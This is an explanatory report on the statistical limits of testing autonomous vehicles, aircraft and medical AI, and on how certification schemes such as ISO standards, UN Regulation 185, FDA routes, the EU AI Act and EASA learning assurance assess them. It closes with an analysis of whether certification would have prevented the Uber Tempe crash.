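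Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, divided equally among ten releases. The latest release accounts for 27.5 million of those miles, which are enough to support an upper bound of 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. To support a lower bound, the company must argue that the earlier miles still count because the software changes did no harm. Waymo's school-bus regression shows how that argument can fail. The company could instead stop changing the software, but a fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need about 15 months to drive 275 million miles on one release, and known faults would have to go unrepaired during that time.

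Engineers who redesign a mechanical part can often test it separately and show that it is at least as good as the old one. This is harder with a neural network, because retraining can alter its response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the fault being fixed.

### Very low failure rates

Aircraft have much stricter targets than cars. A commonly quoted one allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They calculated the chance that it will run for another *t* hours as

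*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

With no other evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure. The same holds for any length of time, so to get even odds of a billion hours without failure, testers would first have to observe a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

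Butler and Finelli also examined methods that might shorten testing, including fixing faults as testing proceeds and extrapolating the improvement. In an experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

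Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.3 years. Flight controls process ten or more inputs every second, so this approach would save little time.

Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are difficult for every team. The same objection applies when a company multiplies the error rates of its cameras and lidar to estimate how often both will fail.

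Despite these results, measuring reliability may still be possible in some cases. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back after two decades and objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

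Cars are a less extreme case than aircraft. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, human driving causes about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, while Butler and Finelli call a system "ultrareliable" only if its failure rate is below one per 10 million hours. A very large fleet could therefore show by driving alone that it matches human drivers, if its software stayed the same for long enough, but no fleet could show through operation alone that it meets the target for aircraft.

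### Rare failures

The calculations so far have treated all failures alike, but a system has many types of failure, and testing finds the common ones first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command-and-control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

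Suppose a car has 10 common types of failure, each occurring once per million miles, and 10,000 rare types, each occurring once per billion miles. Each group initially causes 10 failures per million miles. Suppose also that engineers notice every failure and permanently fix its cause the first time it occurs.

| Miles driven | Common types left | Rare types left | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
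| 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 20.0 |
| 10 million | 0 | 9,900 | 9.9 |
| 20 million | 0 | 9,802 | 9.8 |
| 100 million | 0 | 9,048 | 9.0 |
| 700 million | 0 | 4,966 | 5.0 |

Fixes made during the first 10 million miles of testing halve the failure rate. Over the next 10 million, the engineers fix about 98 more types of failure, nearly ten times the number of common types, but the rate falls by only 1%. They could then truthfully report that they had fixed every failure they had seen, even though the car would still fail about once every 100,000 miles.

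The fleet's log would still give a warning, because the recent rate of new entries estimates how often unseen types of failure will occur. The engineers fix each cause at once, so every new entry is a type that nobody had seen before. In the example, the log would gain about 98 entries in the second 10 million miles, which correctly suggests that unseen types will cause about 9.8 failures per million miles. The estimate does not show what those failures will be, and it holds only if the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions.

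### Counting milder events

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so estimating their rates takes far fewer miles. In the 56.7 million miles covered by Waymo's published comparison, drivers with the national average rates would have caused about 44 reported injuries and 0.6 deaths. Researchers could draw conclusions about injuries from those miles, but not about deaths. Near misses, such as sudden braking or an operator taking over, are even more common.

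To infer a death rate from milder events, researchers must assume a ratio of such events to deaths. American drivers have about 170 reported crashes for every death. An automated car may have a different ratio, for instance if it avoids most minor collisions but occasionally fails to notice a person while travelling at full speed. Uber's records show the risk of relying on milder events. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, the NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving the company's cars in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and a pedestrian vandalised it in two. In the other two, the test car hit a bent bollard and a parked car. None of these events indicated a problem with pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, though reports of operators braking for jaywalkers might have.

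### Scenarios and simulation

Engineers can build a library of dangerous situations and run them on a test track or in simulation, instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian crossing in the dark once every 10,000 miles, and it handles 3,000 different simulated versions of that scene without a collision. By the rule of three, it fails in at most one such encounter in 1,000, or once per 10 million miles. Gathering the same evidence on the road would take 30 million miles of driving.

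The calculation depends on knowing how often the scene really occurs and on choosing versions that are typical of it. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a learned component's failure rate this way, weighting each error by the probability of the input that causes it. They also warn against judging a test by how much of the network it exercises. Programmers often measure the share of a program's statements that their tests run, but a neuron, unlike a statement, has no clear meaning, so a similar measure for neurons may have nothing to do with safety.

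Simulation must also match reality. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that fast computers had made very long tests feasible, but the main doubts, they said, are then about the simulator and the program that decides whether each run has passed. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, for example, assumed perfect sensors, so extra runs could not have shown how often a real sensor would have missed the pedestrian.

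Scenarios missing from the library add an unknown amount to the failure rate. The standard on functional insufficiencies described earlier requires engineers to deal with known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) automates part of that search. A language model reads the requirements and a description of the system and its surroundings, then proposes scenarios. A second model criticises them, and a simulator runs the revised versions. The first model then uses the results to vary scenarios that caused trouble or propose new ones. Hodge and colleagues report that this method found more hazards in simulation than the methods they compared it with.

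Such a generator is useful for finding faults, but it cannot by itself measure how safe a system is. It deliberately produces unusual scenes, so the share that end in failure does not indicate how often the system would fail on real roads. If it stops finding failures, the system may have become safer, or the language model may have stopped producing new kinds of scenes. The language model also works from descriptions written by people, who may have left out the same things as the system's designers.

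### Starting from a belief

Assessors usually know something about a system before testing it, and evidence about its design can reduce the testing required. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states one belief that this evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with that belief.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car is at least ten times as safe as human drivers. At worst, it is exactly ten times as safe if the belief is right, and very slightly more dangerous than a human if the belief is wrong. Let *m* be the number of deaths that human drivers would cause on average over the test miles. After a test with no deaths, the remaining probability that the car is worse than a human is

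0.1e^(−*m*) / (0.9e^(−*m*/10) + 0.1e^(−*m*)).

This falls to 5% when *m* is 0.83, which takes 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If the assessor is only 50% sure at the start, the test takes about 300 million miles, and at 10% it takes about 520 million. The method therefore reduces the miles needed only for assessors who already have good reason to trust the car, and they have to defend that reason. As Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe, more evidence can strengthen such a belief but will rarely remove all doubt.

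A developer's past successes are one possible reason to expect a new system to be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of *n* earlier projects, the chance that it will do so again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), assuming no other knowledge. After ten successes, the chance is about 92%. But the projects have to be similar, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar software projects are. For conventional programs, assessors sometimes argue that careful work may have left no faults at all. Bensalem and colleagues consider this implausible for machine learning, because failures of learned models are too easy to find.

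### Certifying one kind of failure

A regulator could ask for a narrower guarantee. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical tool would then estimate how often the system fails within that range, without access to the system's inner workings.

For an image classifier, the tool makes many copies of one picture, each with random alterations of limited size. For each copy, it records the network's highest score for any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, the tool uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would score above a chosen threshold. A second program repeats this for randomly chosen pictures of one category and averages the results. On networks of about 300 neurons, small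 enough for an exact calculation, the tool's estimates were within 1% of the true values.

Levy and Perl's separation of the two decisions is valuable because society has to choose an acceptable risk however engineers measure it. The guarantee covers only random changes of bounded size. It does not cover deliberate attacks or larger differences, such as a person appearing in an unexpected place instead of at a crosswalk. The second program also tests only pictures that the network classified correctly before any alteration.

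Very low failure rates also remain hard to estimate. The tool calculates them by extending the bell curve beyond the samples it has taken, and a curve that fits a thousand samples well may be badly wrong about events that happen once in a million. Averaging over pictures adds another error. Levy and Perl's bound on it shrinks only with the square root of the number of pictures, so getting the error below 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million pictures.

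### Understanding the design

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that testing can never be enough when a system must fail less than once in a billion demands. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they say that engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design removes them.

Understanding a design helps engineers predict its behavior in cases nobody has tested. An engineer who knows why a valve opens above a certain pressure does not need to try every pressure. A test result applies only to similar situations, and the limits above exist because anyone can test only a few situations. In the Bayesian calculation, understanding the design justifies a strong belief before testing starts.

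Bloomfield and Rushby themselves consider this kind of understanding currently infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment and cannot follow its workings in detail. They therefore want engineers to rely on the network as little as possible and to surround it with guards like those described earlier. Where a guard itself needs machine learning to detect other road users, they suggest combining different kinds of perception and dividing the operational design domain into much smaller ones. Bensalem and colleagues instead seek statistical guarantees for the network itself and work out what these imply for the whole system. Their approach is subject to all the limits on testing.

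If neither understanding nor testing can show before release that a system is safe enough, some of the evidence has to come from use. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning by doing with new technologies, but only where society can tolerate some failures. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot schemes, with regulators reviewing the results on a fixed schedule and changing the safety requirements as they learn more.

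## What certification schemes require of an AI system

Testing alone cannot prove that serious failures are rare enough, so certification schemes also examine how a developer works. The developer has to record which hazards it considered, what it tested and why it thinks the result is safe enough. Some schemes are laws. Others are standards, technical documents written mostly by committees of engineers, which companies must follow only if a law or contract requires it.

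### The common steps

Certification schemes for cars, aircraft and medical devices use different terms but require much the same work in much the same order. Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a hospital campus.

1. The company defines the use and its limits, for instance campus roads in daylight at up to 15 mph. The new UN rules on automated driving require an operational design domain for this purpose. The FDA requires a statement of a medical device's intended use.
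2. It identifies hazards, such as a patient stepping out from behind a parked ambulance. Carmakers use ISO 26262 for hazards that come from faults and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Makers of medical devices use ISO 14971, and Article 9 of the EU's AI Act contains a similar duty.
3. It sets requirements that reduce each hazard. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, covers how to turn a requirement on the whole vehicle into one on a learned component, such as the distance at which it must detect a person.
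4. It shows that its data and tests cover those requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 demands this for cars and Article 10 of the AI Act for high-risk systems. For aircraft, it is part of the guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).
5. It argues in a safety case that the evidence is sufficient, as UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, and the UN rules require.
6. Someone outside the development team assesses the work. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor. The UN rules, American device law and European aviation law give the task to a public authority.
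7. The company monitors the shuttle in service. ISO 21448, the UN rules and Article 72 of the AI Act all require monitoring, and device makers must report injuries to the FDA.
8. It reassesses the system when it makes changes. Article 43 of the AI Act and American device law both require a new assessment if the change is significant.

A hazard missed at the second step will usually be missing from the next three. If nobody thinks of the ambulance, the company writes no requirement for it, collects no images of it and makes no claim about it in the safety case. After that, only an outside assessor or an incident in service is likely to reveal the hazard.

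### Four voluntary standards for cars

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, deals with malfunctions in a car's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries would be (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (E1 to E4) and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). A table in the standard converts the ratings into a safety level, and adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

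For example, engineers might rate a loss of braking S3, E4 and C3, for a total of 10, which is level D. If the fault could matter only in a rare situation (E2), the total would be 8, or level B. In a car without a driver, nobody inside can correct the fault, so C3 is usually the only realistic rating for controllability.

Higher levels require stricter methods of design, review and testing. At level D, the standard also sets a target of less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours from random hardware faults, such as a chip burning out. It sets no comparable target for software, which does not wear out.

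ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, such as a network's failure to detect a person in dark clothing. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They test the known hazardous scenarios, then improve the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance through long test drives, randomised simulation and studies of past accidents. They then treat each one they find as a known scenario.

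The company must decide what risk is acceptable and derive a validation target from it. If it will accept one injury crash per 10 million miles, the rule of three gives a target of 30 million miles without an injury crash. ISO 21448 leaves both numbers to the company but offers principles for choosing them, for instance that a new system should be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to extend both standards to machine learning. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Under it, engineers have to specify, check and maintain a data set like any other safety-related part. If a car must stop for pedestrians at night, the team would work out which distances, clothing and lighting the images need to include, and then check whether they do. The team must also argue that the evidence for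 the finished network's safety is sufficient, since the network will still make errors.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, was its principal author. It contains long lists of topics a safety case must address, from sensor faults to the behaviour of people near the car, and a company that thinks a topic is irrelevant must explain why. The company must also choose measurements that can show whether its claims are true once the vehicle is in service. For example, if the shuttle's safety case includes the claim that it always stops for wheelchair users, every failure to stop counts against the case, even if nobody is hurt. The standard has no pass/fail driving test and no maximum crash rate.

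### American self-certification

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), they must by law use "reasonable care" when certifying that a vehicle meets every applicable federal safety standard. The standards set minimum performance for equipment such as brakes, lamps and seat belts. NHTSA (2020) maintains that the test procedures in the standards are for its own compliance checks, and that manufacturers do not have to design their vehicles so that the agency can run the tests.

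No federal standard covers how well software drives. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that on March 10, 2026, the agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. By law, a federal vehicle standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective test procedures. These rules favour measurable tests, such as stopping for a dummy at a given speed. They make it harder to require a good safety case, because its quality is a matter of judgement.

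The federal process comes closest to approval when a company applies for an exemption to deploy a vehicle that does not meet the standards, such as one without pedals. NHTSA must then publish the application, invite comments, and find that the exemption meets one of four legal grounds and is in the public interest. Under a system announced in June 2025, the agency attaches operating conditions that it can revise as the software develops, so a small, slow service could later get permission to expand. But a robotaxi with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can meet every standard without an exemption, even if its software drives badly.

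NHTSA is also rewriting the standards so that fewer driverless designs need exemptions. In March 2026, it proposed dropping the requirements for windshield wipers and defrosters in automated vehicles without manual controls. That is sensible for a vehicle in which nobody has to see the road, but fewer companies will then have to bring their vehicles to the agency before deployment. States can add their own checks, as California does with its permits.

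### Approval under the UN rules

UN Regulation No. 185 would require automated driving systems to be approved before sale in the countries that apply it. It does not cover driver assistance, which falls under separate rules. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The regulation does not express this standard as a crash rate.

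To get approval, the manufacturer applies to one country's authority. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. It also reviews the safety case and checks whether the manufacturer's scenario analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft rules, notes that authorities would also judge whether the simulation tools are credible and could require demonstrations, audits or further tests. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that each car must record safety-relevant data.

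Other participating countries recognise the approval without repeating the assessment. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements on the competence of authorities would also apply to countries that only accept approvals granted elsewhere. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A manufacturer therefore needs to convince only one authority, and a careless decision by that authority would affect every country that accepts the approval.

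As of early December 2026, the regulation voted on in June is still a draft. UN News expected it to come into force about a month after the vote, but under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, countries have six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027.

The United States, China and Canada take part under a different treaty, for which the forum adopted a parallel text called a Global Technical Regulation. It has the same technical basis but does not bind a country until that country writes it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is expected to start that process but can decline by giving written reasons. The United States voted for the text but has not made it law. China told the forum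 that its national regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

### The FDA's three routes

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. Under the 510(k) route, a company chooses a predicate, a device already legally on the market with the same intended use, and must show that its own device is substantially equivalent. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company must show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most 510(k) applications need no clinical data. For software that analyzes scans, the evidence is often a test on stored scans with known diagnoses, sometimes with a study of whether doctors read scans more accurately with the software.

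Small losses in performance can add up under this route, because each cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first device detects 95% of disease and the FDA treats a new device as equivalent if its detection rate is at most 3 percentage points lower than its predicate's. After four more generations, a device that detects 83% could be on the market, although each device was within 3 points of its predicate. Comparison with a predicate does not by itself prevent this, but the FDA can prevent it by asking for better evidence.

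The De Novo route is for new types of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. The company must show that general rules, together with any special controls for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. This often requires a clinical study. Later devices of the same type can then use the 510(k) route and must meet the same special controls. In 2018, the FDA used the De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy without a specialist reading the photographs. The pass marks in its trial were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears), but these are not a general standard for AI.

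Premarket approval is the route for high-risk devices. The company must provide scientific evidence, normally including clinical trials, that its own device is safe and effective, and it cannot rely on similarity to another product. The FDA also reviews how the company will manufacture the device.

Some hospital software does not have to go through any of these routes. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. For instance, it must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations themselves so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In 2022, four years after Epic released its sepsis model, the FDA said in guidance that software that warns of sepsis does count as a medical device.

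### Approving changes in advance

A company that changes a cleared device must normally submit it to the FDA again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A developer that wants to retrain a model every few months could therefore need a new application each time. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a later update follows the plan, the company can release it without another application.

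Suppose a company wants to retrain its X-ray model as hospitals buy new scanners. Its plan might require testing each retrained model on 2,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data, and allow a release only if sensitivity stays above 90% overall and above 87% for each sex and age band. The company could not release a model under the plan if it missed the threshold for women over 80. If the FDA had authorised the device only for adults, the company also could not use the plan to release a version for children, because the plan must keep within the intended use.

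Requiring every new version to pass its own test partly solves the problem that each software release weakens the evidence from earlier ones. But if the company tries many versions on the same X-rays and releases the one with the best score, some of that score will be luck, so the company needs fresh test cases from time to time. The law also limits gradual decline through predicates by requiring a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one updated later under the plan.

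### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its main safety duties on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an outside assessment. The second is AI for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

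Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider must reduce these risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to discrimination.

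Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and must be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate". European technical standards are meant to supply more detail, but the standards bodies are behind schedule.

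That delay was one reason for the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives July 27 as the date it took effect. It postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The Act treats different products in different ways:

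| System | How the AI Act applies | Who assesses it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as emergency triage | Directly | Usually the provider itself | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | Directly, alongside device law | A notified body | August 2, 2028 |
| Cars | Mostly through vehicle law | Vehicle approval authorities | When vehicle law adds the requirements |
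| Aircraft | Mostly through aviation law | Aviation authorities | When aviation law adds the requirements |
| Machinery | Mostly through machinery law, since the Omnibus | As machinery law provides | New rules due to apply by August 2, 2028 |

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a government has authorised to assess products. If a triage tool is also a medical device covered by the Act's product rules, the provider follows the assessment procedure in medical device law.

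For cars and aircraft, the AI Act mainly requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. The Omnibus added this instruction to seven more articles of the main aviation regulation. "Taking into account" leaves the Commission some freedom, so a carmaker cannot yet tell from the Act what requirements its driving software will have to meet.

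Under the Omnibus, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can also keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A scan reader first sold in July 2028, for example, would still have to comply with medical device law but not with the AI Act's high-risk duties. This could discourage a company from improving a flawed model, because a significant improvement would trigger the full requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

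Another amendment narrows the meaning of "safety component". AI counts as one if its intended purpose, as the provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but not if it is meant only to assist users or improve convenience or efficiency. The change exempts harmless features from a costly assessment, but it also makes classification depend partly on how the provider describes its own product.

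The Omnibus makes it easier to test AI systems for bias. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if they met strict conditions. The amended Act extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, including hospitals, and to developers of other AI. A hospital needs data on ethnicity to check whether a model misses disease more often in one ethnic group than in another.

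After release, providers must monitor their systems and report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment do not. This exemption works much like the FDA's change plans.

### Learning assurance for aircraft

Aviation law requires approval before an aircraft can enter service. For large aeroplanes, a failure that could cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", and the billion-hour target discussed earlier comes from official guidance on that phrase. Engineers calculate such rates for hardware. For software, they follow DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept as a way to comply. It contains no failure rate but lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. Engineers must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back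 to a requirement.

Nobody can trace each of a neural network's learned parameters to a requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that the aviation industry still wants to use such networks because they can help with tasks that conventional engineering handles poorly, such as seeing in bad visibility and predicting the best flight path.

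EASA's answer is learning assurance, which applies the discipline of software assurance to data and training. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W:

1. The developer writes requirements for the learned component and defines the conditions in which it will operate.
2. It derives requirements for the data, collects and labels the data, and checks that they are accurate and cover those conditions.
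3. It chooses a type of model, trains it and checks its performance on data that played no part in training.
4. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and tests it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.
5. It checks the component against the original requirements and independently confirms that the data and training were adequate.

In the third step, the developer also has to show that the model will generalise, meaning that it will do about as well in service as in the test. One common formula says that, with 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the rate measured on *n* independent test cases by at most

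√(ln 20 / 2*n*).

With 10,000 test images, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. Shrinking it to 0.01 points would take about 150 million images, and that margin would hold only if the images were typical of real flights. Critical functions therefore need other safeguards besides learning assurance, such as the guards described earlier.

EASA sets out this approach in a concept paper, which is guidance, not law. Issue 2 of the paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA (2026) proposed Issue 3, which adds advanced automation, where a human may be remote or absent, and systems that learn by trial and error. Consultation on it closed on August 12, 2026. Developers still need practical ways to meet the paper's objectives, and EASA had a consortium spend two years looking for them. The American report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning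 in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

The industry's own standard for airborne machine learning is not finished either. A joint committee of two standards bodies, the American SAE International and the European EUROCAE, has worked on it since 2019. It will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. A companion document on learning by trial and error is due in June 2027. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes ED-324 as the first international standard of its kind. Like DO-178C, it would matter in practice if regulators accepted it as a way to comply with the law.

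### Who sets the pass mark

| Scheme | Binding? | Who checks | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No | The company, with independent reviewers | Only for random hardware failures |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | No | The company or an assessor it hires | The company chooses its own |
| UL 4600 | No | An independent assessor | None |
| US vehicle safety standards | Yes | The manufacturer, with spot checks by NHTSA | For equipment, but not for automated driving |
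| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | A national approval authority | None |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Only where a country adopts it | Depends on the country | None |
| FDA routes | Yes | The FDA | Case by case |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from the dates above | The provider, a notified body or a sector's authority | The provider chooses its own |
| European aircraft certification | Yes | EASA | For catastrophic failures |
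| EASA's concept paper | No | EASA, when a company applies | The applicant proposes its own |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | No, still a draft | Nobody yet | Not yet final |

The fixed numbers apply to equipment, hardware failures and whole aircraft functions. The developer usually proposes the accuracy threshold for a learned component, and the assessor, if there is one, decides whether to accept it.

These schemes generally do not have a public authority set the acceptable error rate of a learned component, although Levy and Perl propose this. One good reason is that software that only sorts a radiologist's worklist can be allowed to miss more than software that replaces the radiologist, so a single error rate would be too strict for one or too lenient for the other. Another is that if a regulator required a failure rate of one in a billion, no test could confirm it. But a developer has an interest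 in choosing a threshold that its product can meet, and in testing the product on patients or roads that are easy to handle. Two assessors may also accept different thresholds for similar products, and outsiders often cannot see either one.

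## Would certification have prevented these failures?

Certification can prevent a failure only if the answer to each of four questions is yes.

1. Was the system within the scheme's scope?
2. Did the scheme require the evidence that turned out to be missing?
3. Would producing that evidence have exposed the fault before anyone was harmed?
4. Could the assessor have stopped the deployment?

If each of the four answers has an 80% chance of being yes, and they are independent, the chance that all four are yes is only 0.8⁴, or 41%. The third question is the hardest to answer because it concerns work that nobody did. The answers also depend on dates, since several of the standards described above are newer than the systems they might have covered.

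### Uber: a known hazard

No binding scheme covered the driving software in Uber's test cars in March 2018. The Volvo met every federal standard that applied to it, and according to the NTSB, adding Uber's system and switching off Volvo's automatic braking did not change that, because no standard required such braking or covered automated driving. Arizona's governor had issued an order 17 days before the crash that required a written statement only from companies testing without a person in the car. Uber had an operator in each car, so it sent nothing. The state also had an oversight committee for self-driving vehicles, but according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety*, it met only twice and decided that further action was unnecessary.

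The voluntary standards that would have helped most came after the crash. UL 4600 appeared in 2020 and ISO 21448 in 2022, after a preliminary version in 2019. ISO 26262 already existed, but it deals with malfunctions. A year before the crash, *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) pointed out that engineers applying the standard mostly used methods that look for failed components, and proposed adding one that also finds hazards when nothing has failed. In 2015, SAE International had published guidelines for testing prototypes on public roads, with advice on training and supervising operators, but following them was voluntary.

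Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist in Bielefeld, thinks a hazard analysis would have exposed the fault. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (Ladkin, 2019), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, he wrote that identifying hazards would surely have shown that Uber's object categories were inappropriate, since pedestrians are a well-known group of vulnerable road users. He thought a decent process would also have flagged the way the software restarted its path prediction whenever it changed an object's label.

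The software could classify a person away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian, but it did not assign them the goal of crossing the road. Ladkin, relying on a news story published before the NTSB's report, thought it had no category for such a person. His argument still holds, because engineers should find either omission when they go through the types of road user and check what the software predicts each one will do.

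People at Uber already knew that jaywalkers were a hazard, since the company trained its operators to watch for them. But it had no safety department or overall safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management. It may have been nobody's job to make sure the software developers learned what the trainers knew.

Exposing the hazard might not have been enough to prevent the crash. Uber could have told a reviewer that the operator would brake for jaywalkers, which is a normal answer for a prototype. The reviewer would then have had to ask how Uber knew its operators were watching the road. The NTSB later recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators, and that the state have a group of experts evaluate the plan before granting a permit.

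Pennsylvania's rules, published four months after the crash, give some idea of how such a review would have worked. A company testing above 25 mph needs either a second operator in the front of the car or extra training for a single one. In Tempe, Uber was testing at up to 45 mph with one operator. Applying is voluntary, but all six companies testing in Pennsylvania had applied by the time of the NTSB's report, and the state made each supply more documents or explanations before it granted a permit. A review like this would probably have kept Uber from running the Tempe tests as it did. That is an inference, and the NTSB notes that no comprehensive study has examined how well state rules work.

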